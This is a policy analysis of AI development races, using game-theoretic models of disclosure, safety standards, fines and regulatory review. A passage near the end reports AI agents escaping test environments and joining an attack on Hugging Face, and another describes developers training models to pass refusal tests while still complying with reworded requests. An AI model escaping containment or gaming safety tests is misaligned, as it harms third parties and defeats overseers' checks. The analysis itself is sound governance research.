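One argument for disclosure is that customers will punish careless developers. This works only if customers care about safety, can tell from the documents which developers were careful, and cut their spending on the others enough to matter. The developer must also expect this loss before it releases the model.

Suppose that in the running example customers learn when a developer has skipped its tests, and the developer loses δ as a result. Releasing untested then earns 5 − δ if the rival tests and 3 − δ if the rival also releases untested. The developer tests if it thinks its rival will test with probability above (2 − δ)/3. A loss of 0.5 lowers this threshold from two-thirds to one-half, and with a loss above 2 the developer tests whatever it expects its rival to do. In the dilemma version, trusting the rival to test is not enough to make a developer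 test, but a loss above 1 makes both testing an equilibrium.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a harsh form of this punishment. Developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer that is found out sells nothing. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 60 percent of the market instead of half. Ignoring the cost of safety and any prize for finishing first, a one-in-six chance of being found out cancels that gain. If unsafe development is three times as fast, the chance must be one in three to cancel the gain.

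*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary model of users, developers and regulators to examine what happens when regulators also need an incentive to enforce the rules. The developer's costs are the same as in Buscemi and colleagues' game for language models, 0.5 for complying and 1.5 for being punished, and regulators punish only developers whose product a user has adopted. Developers therefore do better by complying if the share of users who trust AI, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce the rules, is above one-third. If 60 percent of users trust AI and half of regulators enforce the rules, the result is 0.3, so developers cut corners.

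In the basic version, regulators never enforce the rules because enforcement costs them money and doesn't change whether users adopt AI. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody to catch, and unsafe development returns.

The cycle can end if users trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators in the model earn 4 from each adoption, so once all developers comply, enforcement that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if more than one in eight users adopt on this condition. Enforcement that costs 5 is not worthwhile even if all users do. In that case, users who set this condition may go without AI products that would have been useful to them despite the risk.

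Users still have to find out who is doing a good job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists, who either investigate developers or guess. If commentators always investigate, developers comply even without a regulator. Adoption adds 4 to a developer's payoff and safety subtracts 0.5, so the developer complies if more than one user in eight follows the commentators' advice.

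If commentators guess and are wrong half the time, safe and unsafe developers get good reviews equally often. Under the model's formulas, developers then comply only if the share of users who follow the advice times the share of regulators who enforce exceeds two-thirds.

Commentators need a reason to investigate too. Suppose investigating lowers a commentator's payoff by 0.5, while a correct recommendation adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. Investigating is then better than guessing once more than half of users follow the advice. If investigating instead lowers the payoff by 5, it isn't worthwhile even when a correct recommendation adds 5 and everyone follows it. Balabanova and colleagues find that accurate reporting collapses, and unsafe development increases, when commentators gain little by being right and lose little by being wrong. A duty to publish test results could encourage investigation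 by making it easier, though a vague or heavily redacted report would save a journalist little work.

Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies, so the results are better evidence of whether developers comply than of when they release. In their model, unsafe products harm the customers who use them. In practice, a company has good reason to avoid an AI model that leaks its data, but much less reason to avoid one that helps a stranger build a weapon. Customer pressure is therefore probably weakest for the catastrophic risks that the state laws on frontier models address.

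### When silence counts as bad news

Developers might publish their results even if they had no duty to, because customers would assume the worst about a company that published nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the general argument in 1981.

Suppose that models score 90, 60 or 30 on a safety test, that each score is equally common, and that customers pay more for models they expect to score higher. If no developer publishes its score, customers expect 60. A developer with a score of 90 therefore gains by publishing it. Customers then expect 45 from a silent developer, so developers with a score of 60 publish too, and only those with a score of 30 stay silent. If this reasoning holds, a legal duty to publish gives customers no new information, because they can already infer that a silent developer has the worst score.

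The argument requires developers to have test results that they can prove and that cost nothing to publish. Customers must know that the results exist and draw the right conclusion when they don't see them. If customers assume that a silent developer is average, only the developer that scored 90 gains by publishing. If they realize this and expect a silent developer to have scored 45, the developer that scored 60 publishes too, but the one that scored 30 still benefits from silence. A disclosure duty would expose that developer's score, which gives it a reason to delay the release and improve the model.

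A developer may also stay silent because it has not tested, or because its results would help a rival. The state laws allow redactions, so a gap in a report need not mean bad results. A duty to disclose only the results a developer already has can discourage testing, as can a rule triggered by dangerous capabilities.

Customers' mistakes do not always give a company reason to hide more. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies online platforms that choose how much to tell their users. If users are perfectly rational, a platform does best to put all sufficiently good options under one badge and describe the rest individually. For example, if 30 percent of products are good and users buy when they are at least half sure a product is good, the badge can cover all the good products and an equal number of bad ones, and a perfectly rational user will buy every product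 with the badge.

Users who follow the logit formula would be indifferent about those products and buy only half of them. The platform therefore does better by using the badge more selectively. Feng and colleagues prove that the optimal policy gives less rational users at least as much information as more rational ones. But the platform commits to its policy before it knows what it will have to report. An AI developer that decides how to describe its tests after seeing the results has made no such commitment, so the finding gives little reassurance about voluntary disclosure in AI.

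### Seeing a rival's caution

Disclosure might also calm a race by showing each developer that its rival is being careful. The effect depends on what the developer would have expected without disclosure. Suppose first that the rival's behaviour is fixed, and that disclosure lets the developer see the rival's choice before making its own. In the coordination version of the running example, the developer then tests if the rival tests and releases if the rival releases.

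| Chance that the rival tests | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Chance of testing with errors (λ = 1), without and with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always releases | Tests 50% of the time | 38% and 43% |
| 80% | Always tests | Tests 80% of the time | 60% and 61% |

Without disclosure, the developer chooses according to the two-thirds threshold. Disclosure makes it more careful when the rival tests half the time, because it no longer has to assume the rival will release. But when the rival tests 80 percent of the time, disclosure makes the developer less careful. It would otherwise have tested every time, but now it releases in the 20 percent of cases where it sees the rival release.

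The developer earns more with disclosure in both rows (4.5 instead of 4, and 5.4 instead of 5), so developers may support a disclosure rule that leads to more untested releases. With errors, disclosure can stop reducing testing. At λ = 1 it slightly increases testing even in the hopeful case, but at λ = 4 it reduces testing in that case from 83 to 79 percent.

If the rival knows that the developer is watching, it has a further reason to test. The rival gets 6 if it tests first, because the developer then tests too, but only 3 if it releases first, because the developer then releases. At λ = 1, both test in about 59 percent of cases when one moves first and the other sees its choice, compared with 4 percent when they choose at the same time. This is the most favorable case for disclosure, and it requires that the rival cannot change its choice after the developer has seen it. A published plan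 to test is weaker evidence than a finished test. In the dilemma version, letting the developer see the rival test makes no difference.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends this reasoning to a race over time. Two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the model bears more directly on when to stop developing it than on when to release it.

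If its rival's technology stays where it is, a firm gains by continuing development as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster over the same period. If another month of progress would raise its profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, it continues. If the figures are reversed, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

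If news of a stop arrives slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news rules these out, but each firm then wants to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. Under certain conditions, the firms go too far by an average distance that is at most proportional to the delay.

The effect of faster disclosure also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. The danger is great enough that each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With an intermediate amount, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria, and more transparency can at first make things worse, because a firm that gets news faster loses less by waiting for proof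 that its rival has stopped. This can eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, which returns once news travels fast enough.

Existing disclosure duties inform rivals much more slowly than this requires. A framework describes what a developer intends to do over a long period, a transparency report may appear only on the day of release, and rivals never see the summaries of internal risk that go to California. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this gap by assuming that others see a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. A developer could publicly pause its releases while its internal models keep improving, so a pause in releases is poor evidence of a pause in development.

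### Seeing a rival's progress

Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing how careful it is. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

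If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses only 0.2, because anything higher would tempt its nearest rival to reduce its own safety and overtake it. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a disaster is likely only if a weak team wins. The paper's formulas give the following risks for two teams.

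| Range of capability μ | Enmity e | Risk if each team knows only its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 42% |

Public information is more dangerous in the first three rows. As μ grows, it becomes unlikely that both teams are weak, but not as unlikely that they are close in capability. Public information is safer in the last row because enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more relative to capability. The risk in all four rows would be zero if teams did not know even their own capabilities, but a disclosure law cannot bring that about.

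These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with one that allows for luck. A competitor with a lead of k in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor wins about 52 percent of the time if m = 1 and 65 percent if m = 6.

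Public information then leads competitors that find they are far apart to compete less, and those that find they are close to cut corners. In the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Even at the extreme where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for these values, with or without public information. The harm from publicity may therefore be small even when leads are decisive.

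Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with races between states. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival, and the United States sped up, launching its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, so the Americans overestimated their number and hurried to build more. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have slowed that race. However, the cases were chosen to illustrate the model, and states building weapons, unlike AI developers, have no customers to lose.

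In both models, competitors choose how much safety to adopt without seeing what the others have chosen, so neither model tests whether visible caution would make rivals cautious. Both models show that a report can do harm by revealing progress, even if everything in it about safety is reassuring. The danger is greatest when developers are closely matched and a small lead wins most of the market.

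*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that test results developers share before release could tip off competitors about coming products. Those competitors might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. A disclosure duty can reduce this risk by requiring developers to publish their safety methods in detail but their capability results only in broad terms, or only at release. Customers and journalists then have less information for judging whether a model is safe.

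### Late and missing reports

These arguments all assume that developers publish accurate documents in time for someone to act on them. In practice, developers have often published them after releasing the model. Google opened access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, about three weeks later. It said the first version was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August, about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report and said none was needed because the model was not a frontier model.

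No American law required these documents at the time. Under SB 53, a large developer that published as late as xAI did would now risk a fine. A company could still argue, as OpenAI did, that a particular model does not need a report.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

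The large frontier developers scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, customers punish extreme secrecy but give companies little reward for being more open than average. The 2025 scores predate SB 53, so they cannot measure its effect.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Because the law holds a company to its own framework, developers have a reason to write vague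 frameworks, which protect them better but are less useful to customers and rivals.

Outsiders can check whether a transparency report appeared on the day of a release, but they cannot easily check whether a company sent California its confidential summaries of internal risk, or whether those summaries were complete. The EU's code of practice requires companies to send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public cannot tell whether those arrive on time.

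None of this evidence shows that a disclosure duty changed a release date. The index scores documents, and Google and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 without waiting for theirs. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss before SB 53 was law. To measure an effect on timing, researchers would need to know when each model was ready and when it was released, and compare the gap before and after the duty began. Companies rarely publish the date a model was ready, and the disclosure laws do not require it.

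## Minimum safety standards and their enforcement

Unlike a disclosure duty, a minimum safety standard with a pass mark can stop a developer from releasing a model that tests badly.

The main argument for a common minimum standard is that it stops developers from undercutting one another. Testing takes time and money, so a careful developer can lose customers to a rival that skips it. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will sell products they have not tested enough.

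If nobody can evade a testing standard, no developer can gain by skipping the tests. In the running example, both developers then test and get 6 each, instead of the 3 each they get when both release early. This also holds in the dilemma version, where trust alone could not get both to test. A developer may therefore want a standard that limits its own choices, as long as its rivals have to meet it too.

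The argument depends on three premises: meeting the standard makes models safer, the duty falls on a firm that responds by adding safety, and developers expect to lose more than they gain by breaking the rule.

### Whether the standard measures safety

A developer that knows which test its model must pass can raise the score without making the model much safer. For example, it can train the model to refuse the dangerous requests in the test, but the model may still comply when someone rewords them. The standard then burdens the developer while giving the public little protection and perhaps too much confidence.

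Good standards also take a long time to write. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on technical standards to show companies how to comply. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, partly because the standards were late. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing, and companies would have to guess how to comply.

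Another approach, proposed by the AI Futures Project, is to cap the risk of catastrophe that each company may cause per month, for example at 1 percent, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both such a ceiling and a deadline, meaning a limit on how many months late any level of capability may arrive. The deadline is meant to keep a foreign rival from overtaking a developer that waits too long.

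In the model, a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The monthly hazard, or rate at which catastrophe occurs, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S),

where F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of operating a model for a month, and k is the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Slower progress means more months of operating danger and the same total danger from advances. Delay therefore helps only if the developer learns something in the extra time, or passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster because its computing power has grown.

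In Gan's scenario, the final model would have an operating hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The developer must cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. The government can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the scenario assumes.

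That bound is generous because it leaves no computing power for development. Gan also describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The developer spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

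Under this plan, customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, though they would lose only 13 percent of the services' value over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The five-year loss would then be 4.1 percent, but customers would still lose about half the value in the first two years. A developer would be unlikely to accept either plan voluntarily while its rivals kept selling. Gan assumes that the developer complies and represents the rival only through the deadline. Gan's racing model includes rivals, but each company in it devotes a constant share of its computing power to research.

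A safety standard that applied only once the final model was ready would come too late to keep the hazard below the ceiling. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling after about 13 months, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

Under a risk ceiling, the release date depends on how well safety research goes. One way to enforce the ceiling is for the developer to slow down just enough to stay below it. This requires a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under a rule that fixes shares of computing power, the release dates stay the same and the risk varies instead. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's example of such a rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

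A low monthly ceiling on hazard can also allow a high cumulative risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The risk in Gan's plans is far lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Assessors would lack the same measurement when deciding whether a real company was below its ceiling. The plan of learning first also relies on early lessons remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, safety research must be more productive than the scenario assumes.

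### When a minimum lowers safety

For many AI products, a general developer trains a model and a specialist firm adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the general developer first chooses a level of safety, x. The specialist sees it and can raise it to a final level, y. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

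Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, the firms have agreed to split that revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the general developer adds x and final safety is y, the general developer's profit is y − x² and the specialist's is y − (y − x)². Without a rule, each firm adds 0.5, for a final safety of 1.0, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

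Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The general developer knows the specialist must reach 0.9 regardless, so it adds nothing and saves its own costs. The specialist does all the work and earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is better than withdrawing. Final safety falls to 0.9.

| Minimum | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
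|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 on the specialist | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.2 on the specialist | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.189 | 0 |
| 0.55 on the general developer | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.748 | 0.800 |
| 0.55 on the general developer, 1.2 on the specialist | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.898 | 0.778 |

Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety in this way. If the general developer adds nothing, its profit equals the minimum, so below 0.75 it does better by carrying on as before. A minimum of 1 or more cannot reduce safety below its original level unless it is so strict that the firms abandon the product, which in this example happens above 4.

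Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives each firm a share, some weak minimum backfires. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the general developer's share is larger. By their formulas, the range runs from 0.875 to 1 if the general developer takes a quarter of the revenue, and from about 0.63 to 1 if it takes three-quarters.

A minimum of 1.2 on the specialist alone raises safety to 1.2 but leaves the specialist with no profit. The general developer adds just enough safety to keep the specialist from withdrawing. Minimums of 0.55 and 1.2 on the two firms also raise safety to 1.2, and both earn more than they would without a rule.

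Both firms can gain from a legal minimum because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it. Their joint profit would be highest if each added 1.0 units of safety. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by adding only 0.5. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

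The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither firm would add any without a rule, so a minimum standard could not reduce safety. A standard is therefore more likely to backfire for flaws that buyers notice, such as unreliable medical advice, than for catastrophic risks, where customer pressure is weakest.

The specialist must also be able to supply the safety that the general developer leaves out. If only the general developer can remove a dangerous capability, the specialist cannot meet the standard alone and will withdraw, which gives the general developer a reason to remove that capability.

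The assumption of fixed revenue shares matters less than it might seem. A specialist left with 0.09 would want to renegotiate its share, but in Laufer and colleagues' example, a minimum safety standard still backfires under four different bargaining rules.

The model leaves out rival general developers, which is its most important omission for frontier AI. If a competitor offered a base model with safety of 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.75 instead of 0.09, so competition for specialists might prevent the backfiring. Competition might also revive the race to release first, which the model cannot show because it has no release dates.

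Laufer and colleagues also simulate one general developer and three specialists, all of which invest in both performance and safety. In that example, a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the general developer avoids this.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, but most of its duties for high-risk systems, which often come from specialists, have not yet begun. European law therefore does not currently have the arrangement of duties that backfires. Once the high-risk duties begin, both kinds of firm will have duties.

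### How a small penalty can change behaviour

Suppose the law requires tests before release, and a developer that skips them faces an expected penalty e, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. The penalty changes the running example in the same way as a loss of customers does. In the coordination version, the developer does better by testing if it thinks the probability that its rival will test is at least (2 − e)/3.

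If developers reason perfectly, both developers releasing remains an equilibrium until the penalty e exceeds 2. A smaller penalty can still affect their choices if they make errors. The table uses the logit formula with precision λ = 1.

| Expected penalty e | Belief needed to test, coordination version | Chance of testing, coordination version | Chance of testing, dilemma version |
|---|---|---|---|
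| 0 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 1 | 33% | 80% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 94% | 66% |

Most of the effect in the coordination version comes from what developers expect of each other. If a developer expected its rival to keep testing only 20 percent of the time, a penalty of 0.5 would raise its own chance of testing to about 29 percent. But the rival faces the same penalty and also becomes more likely to test, which makes testing safer for the developer. Each developer's chance of testing keeps rising in response to the other's until both test half the time.

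This feedback is much weaker in the dilemma version, where releasing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to test. A penalty below 1 would not change a perfect reasoner's choice in this version, and only a penalty above 2 makes testing better whatever the rival does. The same law could therefore have a large effect on models that might ruin their own developers but a small one on ordinary releases, where a head start is worth more than the developer's share of the harm.

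A modest penalty may also fail in an industry that is used to releasing early. If developers choose more precisely (λ = 4) and the penalty is 1, they test almost always in one solution and only about 2 percent of the time in another. Companies that have always expected their rivals to release untested models could stay at the second. A regulator might then achieve more by publicly enforcing the rule against one company, which would change what the others expect, than by raising the fine.

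### Fines and revenues

The maximum fines differ so much that they fall at opposite ends of the table above. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company expected to end the year with sales running at more than $20 billion a year. The next table shows how long a company of that size, and one that just qualifies as "large" under the state laws, would take to make sales equal to each maximum fine.

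| Maximum fine | $500 million in annual revenue | $20 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California | 18 hours | 26 minutes |
| $3 million, later violations in New York and Illinois | 2 days | 79 minutes |
| 3% of turnover, EU rules on general-purpose models | At least 11 days | 11 days |
| 7% of turnover, practices the EU prohibits | At least 26 days | 26 days |

The AI Act's highest rate of fines applies to the few things it bans outright. The newest ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and keeps systems that generate non-consensual nudes off the EU market (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

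Suppose one point in the running example is worth $100 million to a developer with $20 billion in revenue. If a California fine of $1 million were certain, e would be 0.01, and the belief needed for testing would fall from 66.7 to 66.3 percent. If a European fine of $600 million were certain, e would be 6, enough to make testing the better choice in both versions. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the European fine would give an e of 0.6, and at λ = 1 developers would test about 60 percent of the time in the coordination version and 24 percent in the dilemma version.

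A state could fine a developer for several violations, so the American totals might be higher. The European figures may overstate the deterrent, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. Even if they always imposed it and detected half of all violations, the expected fine would be 1.5 percent of annual revenue, or five and a half days' sales. A developer that gained more than this by skipping its tests would still profit.

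Losing access to a market can cost a developer more than a fine. The European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU since August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose 3.3 percent of its annual revenue if it were excluded for two months, slightly more than the highest fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

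### Private regulators and the incentive to look

The expected penalty for a violation depends on the chance of detecting it, and somebody has to pay for the people and tools that do this. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments set safety targets and license private regulators, which would compete to inspect AI companies. Each company would have to hire a regulator. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use an evolutionary model to study how a government should pay these regulators.

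In the model, companies race for a large prize. As in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), safe companies pay for precautions, while unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the companies are better off overall being safe once the risk of disaster passes one-third. But the payoffs favour unsafe development until the risk reaches about 78 percent. Bova and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds the dilemma zone.

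A regulator can spend 1 unit on good tools and staff and catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they choose how to behave. The regulator slows any unsafe company it catches, in the main case to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves that company only a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. Because this penalty reduces what a company stands to win, it can deter companies that would treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

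The government could pay the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Or it could use what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, which pays the regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour that the government later discovers. The table shows the regulator's profit if the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
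|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The outcome depends on the middle row, because a good regulator makes companies behave safely and therefore catches nobody and collects no bounty. A larger bounty does not solve this. With a bounty of 2, a good regulator would earn 0.2 from companies that were always unsafe, but −1 again once they learned to behave safely in its presence. Under the vigilant incentive, the government pays the regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour even when there is nobody to catch, and good regulation is worthwhile if the payment is above 1.

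The last row shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. Once companies always act safely, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, so regulators stop investing in good tools and unsafe development can return. Alalawi and colleagues found a similar cycle among public regulators. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, many but not all regulators in the dilemma zone invest in good tools.

In this model, more detection can leave society worse off. When the risk is low and unsafe development is much faster, society gains from speed, and Bova and colleagues count any slowdown as overregulation. They find that a detection rate of about 60 percent brings companies' choices closest to society's interest. A government that inspected companies directly at that rate would make them all develop safely in the dilemma zone, but would also slow them down where the danger was small. Private regulators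 cause less of this slowdown because they stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. If accidents also harm people outside the industry, as in the catastrophes that frontier laws address, overregulation matters less and the case for strict inspection is stronger.

The scheme still needs public expertise, because the government must be able to find failures that the private regulators missed. Companies may also prefer to pay lenient regulators. Bova and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that overlooked growing risks before the 2007–8 financial crisis. Their simulations have 50 AI companies that learn by imitating successful ones, and an industry of five to ten frontier developers may behave differently. How auditors are paid will still matter in Illinois, which requires independent audits from 2028, because an auditor that loses nothing by missing a violation has little reason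 to look hard.

### Penalties imposed so far

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act in August 2026, and it had announced no such fines by early December. There is no well-known case of a penalty under California's SB 53 either.

Regulators have punished AI companies under other laws. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that on July 3, 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, partly because its privacy notice remained in English for more than a year after the Italian launch. The fine enforced data protection law, so it is weak evidence of how regulators will enforce a safety standard for frontier models.

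The EU's AI Office has so far sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A misleading answer can itself lead to a fine, and the office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient.

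A harder case arose when AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' computers. In the best-known incident, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated these incidents as the first test of whether the EU would enforce its rules. On November 6, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. Later that month, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

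Virkkunen's account also shows that detection is uncertain. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A fine for failing to report cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed. These agents escaped during tests, so a penalty for releasing untested models would not have applied.

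## Government review before release and waiting periods

Before a developer releases a model, a government can review it and possibly refuse the release, or require a fixed waiting period that ends without a further decision. A fine for releasing an untested model comes only after the release, when the model may already have caused harm.

### How the two rules change a developer's plans

With a fixed 30-day wait, a developer that submits its model on March 1 can release it on March 31, but with a review it cannot promise its customers a date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a review in which regulators decide based on independent tests. If the tests do not show that a model is acceptably safe, the regulators can require more tests, more safeguards or further training, which means many refusals would delay a release rather than prevent it.

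A review gives developers a reason to do more work before they submit only if careful work improves their chances of approval. Suppose that in the running example a refusal costs a developer 2 points, and that reviewers refuse half of untested models and no tested ones. A developer that submits an untested model then loses 1 point on average. In the coordination version, the developer tests if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that its rival will test, compared with two-thirds without the review. If reviewers also refuse a quarter of tested models by mistake, this threshold rises to one-half. If they cannot tell tested models from untested ones, the threshold returns to two-thirds, and the review adds delay and randomness without giving developers any more reason to test.

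A fixed wait does not reward careful work in this way. It also doesn't change the gap between two developers, since it delays both equally. But it can make skipping tests less profitable if developers may test during the wait. Suppose tests take 60 days and both developers submit on the same day. With a 30-day wait, a developer that runs the tests releases 30 days after a rival that skips them, instead of 60. If that raises the testing developer's payoff from 1 to 2, it needs to be only half sure that its rival will test before testing is the better choice. With a 60-day wait, the rival has no head start, so testing is the better choice even in the dilemma version, provided the tests cost less than the losses they prevent. This benefit disappears if the law requires developers to finish testing before the wait begins.

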